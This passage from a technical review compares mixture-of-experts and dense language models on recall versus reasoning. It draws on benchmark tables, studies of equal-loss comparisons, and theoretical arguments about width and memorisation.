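Jelassi and colleagues plotted scores against total parameters for dense models and for MoE models of three widths. On world knowledge, the curves nearly coincided, so for a given total it made little difference whether a model used all of its parameters on each token or only a small fraction. On commonsense and mathematics, MoE models scored lower than dense models with the same total parameters, and widening the model helped more than adding experts.

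Dense models use far more training compute than MoE models of the same total size. Here, the dense model with 569 million parameters used about 32 times as much as the MoE model with 256 experts and 18 million active parameters. The tie on recall is therefore remarkable, and the MoE model's lower mathematics score is only weak evidence about whether experts are a good use of compute for mathematics.

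The series at fixed width are more informative on this question. In these series, recall kept improving as experts were added and active parameters stayed the same, while reasoning improved at first and then levelled off. This suggests that, at equal compute per token, adding experts helps reasoning less than recall, but not that it makes reasoning worse.

The commonsense result is the weakest of the three. Nearly all the scores fall within a 14-point range, even though the largest model is more than 100 times the size of the smallest. The questions are multiple-choice, and the smallest models scored only slightly above the average of about 31% expected from guessing. The commonsense group also mixes reasoning with recall. ARC, OpenbookQA and SciQ contain school science questions that a model can often answer by remembering the relevant fact, while HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions, which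 are in the knowledge group, often require combining two facts. Mathematics is a clearer test of reasoning, and its scores vary much more.

### How far the size comparison reaches

The training data probably favoured recall. The general-text collection consisted of 37 billion tokens of educational web pages, 14 billion of synthetic textbooks and stories, 12 billion of Wikipedia, and 1 billion from the training sets of nearly all the text benchmarks. The models trained on Wikipedia three times, and the knowledge benchmarks mostly test facts found there. The data also contained three copies of each benchmark's training questions, which Jelassi and colleagues included to familiarise the models with the test format. This data affects both dense and MoE models, but a model with more storage has more to gain when the tested facts appear several times. A model trained on a single pass of less relevant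 text might gain less recall from the same number of experts.

The mathematics collection also contained material close to the tests. Most of the collection, 55 billion tokens, came from Proof-Pile 2, which consists of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and code. Another 7 billion were computer-generated exercises, and about 4 billion were worked problems and instruction data, some derived from the training sets of GSM8K and Hendrycks-MATH. The material close to the tests probably helped the best of these small models average above 40%, and it means a high score can reflect familiarity with a type of problem.

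All the models used the same learning rate, 0.001. The best rate usually falls as a model gets wider, and the Ant Group team found that MoE and dense models do best with different settings. If 0.001 was too high for the widest dense models, they performed worse than they could have. MoE models with large total sizes are compared with these dense models, so the tie on recall would be partly an artefact, and the dense models' true lead on mathematics would be larger than measured.

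The MoE models also used only one kind of routing, top-2 with no cap on the number of tokens an expert could process. They had no shared experts or very small ones, both of which are common in later models. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, tested whether such choices affect benchmark scores. They trained two MoE architectures on a small text collection, each in six configurations ranging from 2 active experts out of 8 to 8 out of 32, with and without a shared expert. Within each architecture, the average score on six benchmarks varied by only about one percentage point. They also report that choosing experts token by token and penalising very large router scores improved reasoning.

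The averages were about 39% and 40%, which suggests that the exact configuration matters little. The evidence is weak, though, because guessing gives 33% and the averages combine knowledge tests such as MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with commonsense tests. A design that improved reasoning and weakened recall by the same amount would have the same average.

The largest uncertainty is whether these results hold for bigger models. The biggest MoE models of Jelassi and colleagues had 200 million active parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. Undertraining is unlikely to explain the results, because training used about 63 billion tokens, which is between 300 and 3,500 tokens per active parameter for the MoE models and 30 for even the largest dense model. But narrow models may lack room for mathematics that wider ones have. If reasoning requires some minimum width, extra experts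 could help little below it and more above it, and results from models with widths of 256 to 1,024 would be a poor guide to models with widths of many thousands.

### Remembering the training problems

If experts mainly add memory, an MoE model trained on mathematics might memorize solutions where a dense model learns methods. Jelassi and colleagues checked for this by testing models on both training problems and new ones. They randomly sampled 6,319 problems from OpenMathInstruct, a part of the training data containing 1.8 million problems with solutions written by an earlier MoE model. Of these, 1,319 resembled GSM8K and 5,000 resembled Hendrycks-MATH, the same numbers as in the two test sets. The train-test gap is accuracy on the training problems minus accuracy on the test problems.

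Above 159 million total parameters, the gap between training and test accuracy was larger in MoE models than in dense models of the same total size. The largest gaps were roughly 30 percentage points on GSM8K and 45 on Hendrycks-MATH. Jelassi and colleagues take this as a sign that MoE models memorise more of their training problems, and suggest that memorisation may be harming their reasoning.

The first conclusion is plausible, even though the models made only a single pass through OpenMathInstruct. The dataset's problems come from the training sets of GSM8K and Hendrycks-MATH, which contain about 15,000 problems between them. With 1.8 million solutions, each problem appears about 120 times on average, with a different solution each time, so a model has many chances to memorise the answer in one pass.

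The second conclusion doesn't follow from the gap. Suppose a dense model solves 50% of the training problems and 40% of the test problems, and an MoE model solves 60% and 40%. The MoE model's gap is twice as large, but it is just as good at new problems and has only remembered more old ones. In the actual comparison, the MoE models also had lower average mathematics scores than dense models of the same total size, so part of the larger gap probably comes from lower test scores. Those lower scores may again be due to the dense models using more compute per token. To show that memorisation does harm, an experimenter would have to change how much a model memorises, for instance by removing the repeated problems, and see whether its score on new problems rises.

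### Five times the storage for the same arithmetic

The experiments so far mostly compare MoE models with dense ones. Wong and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, compared MoE models with other MoE models that store five to six times as many parameters but use the same compute per token. They start from the compute needed for routing, which is negligible with a few dozen full-sized experts but can exceed that of the experts themselves when there are thousands of very small ones.

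An ordinary router compares a token's vector of h numbers with one of the same length for each of M experts, which takes M × h multiplications. The router in *MoRE* first compresses the token's vector to r numbers, then compares the result with r numbers for each expert, which takes (M + h) × r multiplications. With h = 512, an ordinary router needs about 524,000 multiplications per token to score 1,024 experts. With r = 64, the *MoRE* router can score 8,192 experts, eight times as many, with about 557,000 multiplications.

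Wong and colleagues trained four pairs of models on 40 billion tokens of text, which included the benchmarks' training sets, following the general-text recipe of Jelassi and colleagues. For each pair, the table gives the result for the ordinary MoE model first, then for the model with more experts.

| Total parameters (billions) | Perplexity | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | ARC-Easy | SciQ | WinoGrande |
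|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 → 1.50 | 14.0 → 12.0 | 16.6 → 20.2 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 56.3 → 63.3 | 79.6 → 80.2 | 50.2 → 53.5 |
| 0.36 → 1.91 | 14.0 → 12.7 | 16.3 → 17.1 | 5.7 → 6.9 | 57.3 → 60.4 | 75.8 → 77.7 | 51.5 → 50.3 |
| 0.66 → 3.76 | 12.8 → 11.9 | 18.1 → 20.8 | 6.0 → 7.6 | 59.7 → 60.3 | 76.3 → 78.7 | 51.2 → 54.7 |
| 1.27 → 7.92 | 12.4 → 11.9 | 21.7 → 22.2 | 8.8 → 8.7 | 60.9 → 61.7 | 77.1 → 81.5 | 53.7 → 51.7 |

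Perplexity fell in every pair. TriviaQA scores rose clearly in three of them, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. In the largest pair, the TriviaQA score rose by only 0.5 points, which is within the statistical error, and the Natural Questions score did not change. Wong and colleagues suggest that this pair needed more training text. The larger model saw only about five tokens per total parameter, and in a separate test the perplexity advantage grew with the number of tokens.

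The gains were broader than the paper's summary of better recall and unchanged reasoning ability. ARC-Easy scores rose by 7 points in the first pair and 3 in the second, and SciQ scores rose by more than 4 in the last pair. HellaSwag scores, which the table leaves out, rose by more than 5 points in the first pair and by about 2 and 1.5 in the two largest pairs. Not all of these changes are reliable, since differences of less than about 3 points on ARC-Easy or 4 on SciQ could be due to the choice of test questions. But HellaSwag has many more questions, and its gains in all three pairs exceed twice the statistical error.

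Some of this may still be recall. ARC-Easy and SciQ are science tests, and a model that stores more facts should do better on them. HellaSwag is harder to explain that way, because the model has to choose a plausible continuation of an everyday scene. WinoGrande, in which the model has to work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to, comes closest to pure reasoning and showed no consistent change. But all eight WinoGrande scores lie between 50% and 55%, and guessing gives 50%. An improvement would have been hard to detect in models this weak at the task, so the flat scores don't show that adding experts doesn't help. The tests included no mathematics or code, so they can't be compared with the clearest reasoning result from the earlier study.

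The pairs are also unlike most MoE models in use. By Wong and colleagues' compute formula, the ordinary router took between a third and four fifths of the arithmetic in the baseline MoE layers. Few designers would accept so much routing, and a model with fewer, larger experts has less routing arithmetic to save. The extra parameters take up memory and can make training slower than for the smaller model, because the optimiser has to update them all.

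In a further test with a width of 512 and 10 billion training tokens, Wong and colleagues kept compute per token fixed and reduced r from 256 to 16, which raised the number of experts from 64 to 8,704. Perplexity fell from 18.35 to 14.90, but most of that improvement was reached at r = 64, so past some point a cruder router offsets much of the gain from extra experts.

Three of the larger models in the table, with 1.5, 3.8 and 7.9 billion total parameters, reached almost the same perplexity, between 11.92 and 11.96. Their HellaSwag scores are within 0.3 points of each other, but their TriviaQA scores rise with total size, from 20.2 to 20.8 to 22.2. The perplexities match by chance, and the models also differ in width and expert size, so this is not a controlled experiment. The pattern does agree with Jelassi and colleagues' comparison of dense and MoE models at equal perplexity, in which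 the MoE models did better on world knowledge and about the same on reasoning.

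## Do models with equal loss reason equally well?

Researchers test whether models with equal loss are equally capable by plotting benchmark scores against loss for dense and MoE models, or for MoE models of different sparsity. Loss is a good guide to the ability a benchmark measures if all the points fall on one curve, but not if the sparser models lie above or below the others.

In four studies that made this comparison, sparser models did better on recall, relative to their loss, than on at least some tests of reasoning. The studies disagree about which of the two differs from what the loss would predict. Jelassi and colleagues found that sparser models do better on recall than their loss would predict, and about as well as predicted on reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues found that recall matches the prediction, while performance on mathematics and code is worse than predicted and can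 even decline as the number of experts grows.

### Fine-tuned models from 2021

Fedus and colleagues at Google reported an early version of the pattern. They pretrained MoE models, which they called Switch models, and dense models from the T5 family. They then fine-tuned each model, continuing its training on examples of a particular task, and plotted two scores against pretraining loss. They used SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, as a proxy for reasoning, and TriviaQA as a proxy for factual knowledge.

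At equal perplexity, the dense models often did better on SuperGLUE, especially at the largest sizes, while the Switch models seemed to do better on TriviaQA. Fedus and colleagues wrote that the two types performed similarly at small and medium sizes, and that confirming the pattern would take more data.

Switch-Base, one of the smaller models with published scores, has about 7 billion total parameters but uses the same compute per token as T5-Base, a dense model with 223 million. T5-Large is also dense and uses 3.4 times as much compute per token. Partway through pretraining, after 500,000 steps, Switch-Base had a slightly lower loss than T5-Large. If test scores depended only on loss, Switch-Base should match or beat T5-Large on every test.

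| | T5-Base | Switch-Base | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.556 | 1.306 | 1.350 |
| TriviaQA | 24.5 | 30.7 | 29.5 |
| Natural Questions | 25.8 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| WebQuestions | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| SuperGLUE | 75.1 | 79.5 | 82.7 |
| WinoGrande | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 56.7 | 61.3 | 68.8 |

Switch-Base beats T5-Large only on TriviaQA. It scores slightly lower on the other two recall tests, by margins that could be chance, and much lower on SuperGLUE, WinoGrande and ARC-Easy. So medium-sized mixture-of-experts models already reasoned worse than dense models at equal loss, and their recall advantage was less consistent than the TriviaQA result alone suggests. Switch-Base still beats T5-Base, which had the same training compute, on every test in the table.

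The scores of the largest models are harder to interpret because the models did not have equal loss. Switch-XXL, with 395 billion total parameters, scored lower than the dense T5-XXL on SuperGLUE (87.5 against 89.3) but higher on TriviaQA (47.5 against 42.9), which looks like the same pattern. Switch-XXL had a clearly lower loss after the same number of steps (1.008 against 1.095), while the T5-XXL used for the published scores had trained on about twice as much text.

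Comparing two Switch models is more informative. Switch-C has 1.6 trillion total parameters, four times as many as Switch-XXL, but does about a seventh as much computation per token, according to the listed figures. Fedus and colleagues described the two models' perplexities as similar, but Switch-C scored 87.7 on SQuAD and Switch-XXL scored 89.6. SQuAD gives the model a passage and asks a question whose answer is in it, so stored facts help little. Switch-XXL's loss was 0.035 lower, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

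Fine-tuning also complicates all these results. An MoE model has many more parameters, so it overfits a small set of task examples more easily. Fedus and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained Switch model with different amounts of dropout, which limits overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Its SuperGLUE score ranged from 70.7 to 73.2. That 2.5-point spread is nearly as large as Switch-Base's 3.2-point deficit against T5-Large, so the MoE models may have been harder to fine-tune rather than worse at reasoning. Abnar and colleagues and Nakamura and colleagues avoid the problem by testing pretrained models directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt.

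### When recall runs ahead and reasoning keeps pace

Jelassi and colleagues made the comparison using the two collections of models from the previous section, one trained on general text and one on mathematics. They measured perplexity on 5,000 sequences held out from each collection's training data. At equal perplexity, the MoE models did consistently better than the dense ones on world knowledge and about the same on commonsense and mathematics. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a given loss in several ways, for example by memorising more or by reasoning better, and that the MoE design favours memorising.

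This and their finding that MoE models are worse at mathematics than dense models with the same total parameters can both hold. An MoE model usually has a higher loss than such a dense model, and the findings agree if its mathematics is worse by about as much as you would expect from that higher loss.

Mathematics and commonsense scores levelled off when Jelassi and colleagues added experts at a fixed width, a third finding that fits less easily with the other two. If perplexity had kept falling, the models with the most experts should have scored lower than dense models with the same perplexity. The plot of scores against perplexity shows no clear shortfall, so either perplexity levelled off too or the shortfall was too small to stand out among so few models. The finding that models with equal perplexity reason about equally well is therefore rough, and it doesn't rule out a modest reasoning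 deficit at high sparsity.

The choice of text also matters. Two models with equal perplexity on the mathematics collection predict worked solutions and mathematical papers equally well, so they are likely to be similarly good at solving problems. Matching models on general text is a harder test of whether equal loss means equal reasoning, because the models could reach the same loss through different mixtures of facts and reasoning.

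### When only reading comprehension falls behind

Abnar and colleagues tested the models from their experiments on sparsity at a fixed budget and plotted each benchmark's error against pretraining loss. For language understanding, commonsense and world knowledge, error closely followed loss at every level of sparsity, and the relationship was about the same in dense and sparse models.

Reading comprehension was the exception. At equal loss, denser models did better on SQuAD, CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). Abnar and colleagues conjecture that these tasks depend more on processing the input than on stored knowledge, and that sparse models do too little computation on each token to match denser ones. They say this needs further analysis.

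The effect is small. In their appendix, they call it a slight advantage for denser models, and in the caption of the detailed plots they write that sparsity does not change the relationship at all. The effect does agree with the difference between the two Switch models on SQuAD, though it was measured in a different kind of model and without fine-tuning. SuperGLUE includes BoolQ and two other tasks that ask questions about a passage, so the early SuperGLUE result may also partly reflect reading comprehension.

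The comparison included no mathematics or code, so it can't settle whether mathematical performance follows loss. It also doesn't contradict the recall advantage that Jelassi and colleagues found. Its world-knowledge tests were TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the two sets of ARC science questions. Unlike TriviaQA, none of these requires recalling obscure facts, so an MoE model's extra storage was less likely to improve its scores.

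### When lower loss goes with worse mathematics

Nakamura and colleagues tested the relationship over a much wider range of designs. Their models have 16 layers and no shared experts. They varied the width (512, 1,024 or 2,048), the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number of experts that each token uses (2, 4, 8 or 16), with fewer combinations at the largest width. The sparsest models use 2 of 256 experts, a sparsity of 99.2%. The study mostly compares sparser MoE models with less sparse ones, rather than with ordinary dense models.

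Every model trained on the same 125 billion tokens: 43 billion of web text, 49 billion of scientific papers, reference works and books, 32 billion of mathematics, and 1 billion of code. With this much mathematics, fairly small models can solve a useful share of school-level problems. For example, one model with 16 experts solved 32% of GSM8K. Researchers can therefore see scores fall as well as rise, which is difficult when a model is close to guessing.

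The researchers first fixed the width and the number of experts used per token, then increased the total number of experts. Training loss fell steadily, as earlier scaling studies would predict. Task loss also fell on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, and accuracy rose. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, a larger set of altered GSM8K problems, task loss fell and then rose. GSM8K accuracy also stopped improving reliably, and in some series it declined.

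The turning point depends on the number of active parameters. Models with more active parameters kept improving at mathematics down to a lower pretraining loss, and their best task loss was also lower. TriviaQA and HellaSwag did not show this pattern. When Nakamura and colleagues also plotted checkpoints saved during training, error on TriviaQA and HellaSwag still followed training loss almost regardless of sparsity, but error on GSM8K differed clearly between sparser and denser models with the same training loss.

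A sparser model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens, so its checkpoint at equal loss has also trained on fewer mathematical problems, which could explain some of its deficit. This can't explain the turning point, however, because the finished models had all trained on the same text.

Past the turning point, a model with more experts has lower loss but is worse at mathematics than one with fewer experts and almost the same training compute. This is a stronger result than mathematics improving more slowly than loss. A developer who chose the number of experts by loss alone would have ended up with a model that was worse at mathematics.

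The point at which a model becomes too sparse depends on its active compute. Among models with few active parameters, greater sparsity helped on all four benchmarks, including the two mathematical ones. Among models with many active parameters, it still helped on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, but the best models at mathematics were less sparse. Abnar and colleagues had expected the opposite trend for reading comprehension. They reasoned that sparse models might lag less at larger budgets, because the best models for those budgets do more computation per token.

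The two expectations differ partly because Nakamura and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed. Their wider models have more active parameters, but their experts are also larger, so the models have many more parameters in total. Based on the stated dimensions, a model with a width of 2,048 and 128 experts per layer has about 52 billion parameters and was trained on only 2.4 tokens per parameter. Developers usually train larger models on more text. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that with more text, the best sparsity could rise again, even for reasoning.

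### The same pattern in code

To find out whether the result was specific to mathematics, Nakamura and colleagues trained another set of models on 95 billion tokens of educational Python code and 30 billion tokens of web text. They tested them on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks on which a model gets credit only if its program passes the tests. As in mathematics, task loss fell and then rose as they added experts to a fixed design, and with many active parameters the best models were less sparse. Stricter versions of both benchmarks gave similar results.

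The evidence from code is weaker because HumanEval has only 164 problems. If a model solves 20% of them, its score has a standard error of about three percentage points. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, and its standard error is little more than one point at the scores in question. The smooth curves in task loss make chance a less likely explanation, but small differences in HumanEval accuracy mean little.

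The other reason is that the models went through the Python data four times, so a model with a lot of storage could lower its training loss by remembering particular programs. Nakamura and colleagues note that validation loss, measured on text outside the training set, did not fully converge for the largest coding models. Training loss may therefore overstate how well these models had learned to predict new code. The main models mostly trained on fresh text, so this objection applies less to their result.

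### Testing the mathematics result

A model trained on problems resembling GSM8K might do well on it by remembering them. Nakamura and colleagues therefore removed the main sources related to the benchmark, including its own training problems and several synthetic collections based on them. They replaced the removed text, about 6 billion tokens, with more of the other mathematical text. GSM8K scores fell, as expected, but their relationship to sparsity stayed the same, so familiar problems had raised the scores without causing the turning point.

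Models with 32 layers reached their best mathematics scores at a similar ratio of training tokens to total parameters as those with 16. Their scores also declined when that ratio became too low, so the decline is not limited to the shallower networks. Models with different numbers of experts solved partly different sets of GSM8K problems, and the denser models missed some that the sparser ones solved.

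The learning-rate experiment matters most for matching models by loss. Nakamura and colleagues kept the design fixed, with 16 experts and two used per token, and changed the learning rate and the size of the random values that the parameters start from. At equal training loss, TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores were nearly the same under all settings, but lower learning rates and smaller starting values gave better accuracy in mathematics.

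Equal loss therefore doesn't guarantee equal reasoning, even between two models with identical architectures. Nakamura and colleagues cite *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), by Hong Liu and colleagues, for the finding that different optimisers or architectures can produce the same loss but very different reasoning scores. They also cite the 2025 report on GLM-4.5, a Chinese MoE model, for the observation that models with identical training loss can differ markedly in reasoning. Sparsity is one of several choices that can make models with equal loss reason differently.

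It is unclear why the learning rate has this effect. A common idea is that models generalise better when training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Nakamura and colleagues estimated flatness and found that higher learning rates led to flatter regions. Yet the lower rates gave better reasoning, so flatness alone doesn't explain the difference.

The experiment also raises a problem for the main result. All the main models used the same peak learning rate, 0.0004. Nakamura and colleagues write that the effect of sparsity persists when they control for the learning rate, but their sweep covered only models with 16 experts. It doesn't show that a model with 128 or 256 experts would still fall behind at its own best learning rate. The Ant Group team found that the best learning rate and batch size differ between dense and MoE models, so the shared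 learning rate could plausibly explain why the models with more experts fell behind. For that to be true, an unsuitable learning rate would have to harm performance on mathematics while barely changing the loss or the TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores, and the sweep suggests that it can.

As a last check, Nakamura and colleagues trained a model with a width of 2,048 and 16 experts, two of them active per token, on 1 trillion tokens, eight times the usual amount.

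| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Recall nearly doubled, while mathematics scores improved by only a few points. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of good mathematical text, and the composition of their data supports that explanation. Web text made up about a third of the data in the shorter run and more than four fifths in the longer one. Based on their listed sources, the shorter run contained about 32 billion tokens of mathematics and the longer run about 67 billion, so the longer run used eight times as much text but only about twice as much mathematics.

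The model's TriviaQA score rose by 26 points in this run without any additional parameters, so recall depends on more than storage. The run used only one level of sparsity, so it doesn't show whether more data would remove the disadvantage of very sparse models. Testing this would require training the whole series, from 8 experts to 128 or more, on several times as much text with the same share of mathematics.

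### Different labels for the same test

The studies classify some benchmarks differently, including HellaSwag, and some of their disagreement comes from these labels. The table shows how each study classifies each benchmark. A dash means the study did not use that benchmark to compare its pretrained models.

| Benchmark | Fedus and colleagues | Jelassi and colleagues | Abnar and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues |
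|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Knowledge | World knowledge | – | Memorisation |
| ARC | Question answering | Commonsense | World knowledge | – |
| HellaSwag | – | Commonsense | Language understanding | Memorisation |
| WinoGrande | Commonsense | Commonsense | Language understanding | – |
| SQuAD | Reasoning | – | Reading comprehension | – |
| GSM8K | – | Mathematics | – | Mathematics |

Jelassi and colleagues count their commonsense group, which includes HellaSwag, as reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag as memorisation. HellaSwag performance followed loss in every study that used it. Depending on the label, this is evidence that either reasoning or memorisation keeps pace with loss.

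The term "reading comprehension" is even more confusing. Nakamura and colleagues apply it to TriviaQA when they describe their tests, then group TriviaQA with memorisation in their analysis. Abnar and colleagues use it for tasks in which the answer is in a passage given to the model. Someone who compared only the category names would conclude that sparsity both harms reading comprehension and leaves it unaffected.

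The results are more consistent when grouped by task. Scores on tests of everyday plausibility, such as HellaSwag, follow loss at any sparsity. On tests of factual recall, sparse models score as well as their loss predicts, or better. Denser models do slightly better than sparse ones with the same loss on questions about a given passage. The studies clearly differ only on mathematics and code, where Jelassi and colleagues found no deficit and Nakamura and colleagues found a large one in very sparse models.

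### Reconciling the mathematics results

The range of models tested accounts for much of this difference. Jelassi and colleagues trained small MoE models, and judging by the stated dimensions, even the largest was trained on at least about 15 tokens per total parameter. In the Tokyo experiments, mathematics scores were highest at around 20 tokens per total parameter and declined when the ratio fell well below that. Jelassi and colleagues had few, if any, models with ratios that low. Their scores levelled off as they added experts, as one would expect near the top of a curve that later turns down.

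Among models with few active parameters, Nakamura and colleagues also found that sparser models were better at mathematics, so an experiment confined to small models would have missed the reversal.

The comparison probably also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Suppose, for simplicity, that 20% of the tokens in a text depend on recall and 80% on working from the context. If an MoE model has the same overall loss as a dense one but a loss 0.08 lower on the recall tokens, its loss must be 0.02 higher on the others, because 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.8 × 0.02. The MoE model would then score well above the dense one on recall benchmarks and about the same on reasoning benchmarks. If the proportions were reversed, a loss 0.02 lower on the recall tokens would be offset by a loss 0.08 higher on the others, and the MoE model would score about the same on recall but worse on reasoning.

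The same difference between MoE and dense models could therefore produce either finding, depending on the text. Nobody has divided these studies' training tokens in this way, so the proportions are unknown. The idea fits the results of Jelassi and colleagues, who measured their mathematics models' perplexity on mathematical text and found that scores improved along with it. In the main Tokyo experiment, only about a quarter of the text was mathematics, so a model could lower its loss considerably by getting better at everything else.

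The coding models are a partial counterexample. About three quarters of their training text was Python, yet their programming scores still did not keep up with the improvement in loss. The repeated data may be responsible, since a model can lower its loss on code by memorizing programs as well as by learning to write them. An experimenter could separate the explanations by comparing the accuracy of models matched on their loss for new mathematical problems alone. If the sparser models still did worse, the mixture of training text could not be the reason.

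## Why would stored parameters help recall more than reasoning?

Adding experts lets a model store more, but each token's vector stays the same length, the computation per token stays about the same, and there is no additional text to train the extra parameters. Researchers have proposed each of these limits as the reason reasoning improves less than recall.

### What a narrow vector cannot carry

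Jelassi and colleagues base their argument about width on a small graph problem called the length-2 path problem. The input lists the connections in a graph with a set of points V. The source and destination are the same two points in every question, and the model has to decide whether a path of exactly two steps joins them. Such a path exists if some third point connects to both. Their proof also applies to harder tasks, such as finding shortest paths.

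The proof, which adapts one by Sanford and colleagues (2024), treats the problem as a conversation. Alice knows which points connect to the source, Bob knows which connect to the destination, and they want to find out whether their lists overlap. In the worst case they have to exchange about as many bits as there are points. In a one-layer transformer, the answer comes from the last token, which learns about the two lists only through attention. Attention supplies it with mH numbers, where m is the width and H the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step, each of which produces m numbers in this set-up). If each number has about log N bits, where N is the length of the input, all of them together must hold enough bits to settle the question. This gives the bound

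mH = Ω(|V| / log N),

which means that mH must be at least some constant times |V| / log N.

The number of experts doesn't appear in the bound. Experts work on the vector that attention has already produced, and the proof holds for any function applied at that stage, so adding experts can't recover information the vector lacks.

A dense model of width |V| can solve the problem with a single attention head. Each position in its vector stands for one point of the graph. A connection between point i and either the source or the destination puts one unit in position i. Attention then averages the tokens, which scales all the units down equally. Suppose there are four other points, the source connects to points 1 and 3, and the destination connects to points 2 and 3. The result is proportional to (1, 1, 2, 0), and the feed-forward network only has to detect that one entry is twice the size of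 a single scaled unit.

To compare the two designs, Jelassi and colleagues give them the same total size. A dense model of width m_d has on the order of m_d² parameters, and an MoE model of width m_s with K experts has on the order of K × m_s². If the totals are equal, then

m_s = m_d / √K.

With 64 experts, the MoE model is an eighth as wide as the dense one. A dense model of width |V| can solve the problem. If the number of experts K exceeds some multiple of (log N)², the corresponding MoE model is narrower than the bound requires, so it must fail on some graphs that the dense model gets right. For an input of 1,000 tokens, (log₂ N)² is about 100, but the proof doesn't specify the multiple, so 100 is not a usable threshold.

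This difference comes entirely from matching the models on total size, which makes the dense model √K times as wide, with about K times as much arithmetic per token. At equal width there is no difference, because the same lower bound holds for dense models and an MoE model of width |V| could use the same construction. The theorem shows that experts can't replace width on this problem, but it gives no reason to think they do any harm.

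The bound also applies only to one-layer models that answer immediately. A model with dozens of layers can combine the two lists in stages, and a model that writes out intermediate steps applies attention again for every token it writes. The bound doesn't explain the same team's shortest-path experiment either. Those graphs had 50 points, and the narrowest models had a width of 256, about five times what the construction needs. Longer paths are harder, and so is learning a method from examples, but this bound can't have limited the narrow models. Jelassi and colleagues expect their findings to hold in much larger models because of the "strong theoretical underpinning", but a theorem about one-layer models is weak support for that.

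One theoretical result shows that experts can help with more than memory. In a 2022 paper cited by Jelassi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues constructed a classification problem on which a model with several experts provably outperforms a model with one. Experts presumably help in this way when problems fall into types that need different methods and the router can separate those types.

### Why memory divides so easily

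The companion result is about pure memorisation. The model receives n sequences of random numbers, each with an arbitrary label of +1 or −1. As in the phone book, there is no rule to discover, and the model has to give the right label for every sequence.

A counting argument gives the minimum size of a dense model that can memorize any binary labeling of n sequences. There are 2ⁿ such labelings, and a model with W parameters of c bits each has at most 2^(cW) different settings, so cW must be at least n. Since c grows only logarithmically, the model needs roughly n parameters, and it uses all of them on every input. The same count applies to the total parameters of an MoE model, so using experts doesn't let each parameter store more. It saves computation, because the model runs only the expert that stores the answer.

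Jelassi and colleagues prove this by describing such a model. Attention averages each sequence into one vector, and the router looks only at the signs of its first log₂ K entries. With eight experts, three signs give eight combinations, one for each expert. Because the inputs are random, each expert receives about n/K of them, and it can memorise its share with about n/K parameters. The router needs another K × m. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the totals are:

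- active parameters: n/K + Km
- total parameters: n + Km

More experts make each expert smaller but the router larger, and the best balance for n items and a width of m is K = √(n/m) experts. With 100 million items and a width of 10,000, that is 100 experts. Each expert needs about a million parameters, as does the router, so about 2 million parameters are active, compared with 100 million in a dense model.

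Together, the two proofs plausibly explain why stored parameters help recall more than reasoning. One expert can store a memorised item, so the router only has to select that expert. Answering a path question requires bringing information from two places into the same vector, and extra storage doesn't help with that.

Unlike a random sequence, a real fact appears in many different wordings. The router may send these to different experts, and the model might then have to store the fact more than once. The proof also shows that a suitable MoE model exists, but doesn't show that training would find it. However, in the experiments with real text, MoE models came close to dense models of the same total size on world knowledge, so neither problem seems to reduce recall much in practice.

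### More computation without more storage

If reasoning suffers because the model computes too little on each token, then extra computation without extra storage should help reasoning more than recall. Researchers can test this with looped models, which send each token through the same block of layers several times before making a prediction. Four layers looped six times have the parameters of a 4-layer model but the depth and computation of a 24-layer one. Adding experts does the reverse, increasing parameters with little extra computation per token.

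In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared looped and ordinary models trained on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a large open text collection. Their main reference model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. Besides perplexity, they measured average accuracy on four groups of tasks: recall questions such as TriviaQA, questions about a given passage, arithmetic word problems, and short chains of variable assignments. An example of the last is "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", which a model can't answer from stored facts.

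| Model | Relative compute per token | Perplexity | Recall | Passage questions | Word problems | Variable chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 4 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 24 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 12 layers | 12 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 24 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers | 24 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

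Looping the 4-layer model closed about half of its gap to the 24-layer model in perplexity and recall. It closed 61% of the gap on passage questions and 77% on word problems, and the looped model outperformed the 24-layer model on variable chains. Results were similar for models with 6 and 8 layers.

Saunshi and colleagues also plotted scores against perplexity during training. At the same perplexity, looped and ordinary models scored nearly the same on recall, but looped models scored higher on passage questions and word problems. The Tokyo results on sparsity show nearly the opposite pattern for reasoning. Recall follows the loss in both cases, but reasoning improves less than the loss would suggest when designers add stored parameters, and more when they add computation. The passage questions also fit this pattern, since Abnar and colleagues found a small disadvantage for sparse models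 on those tasks.

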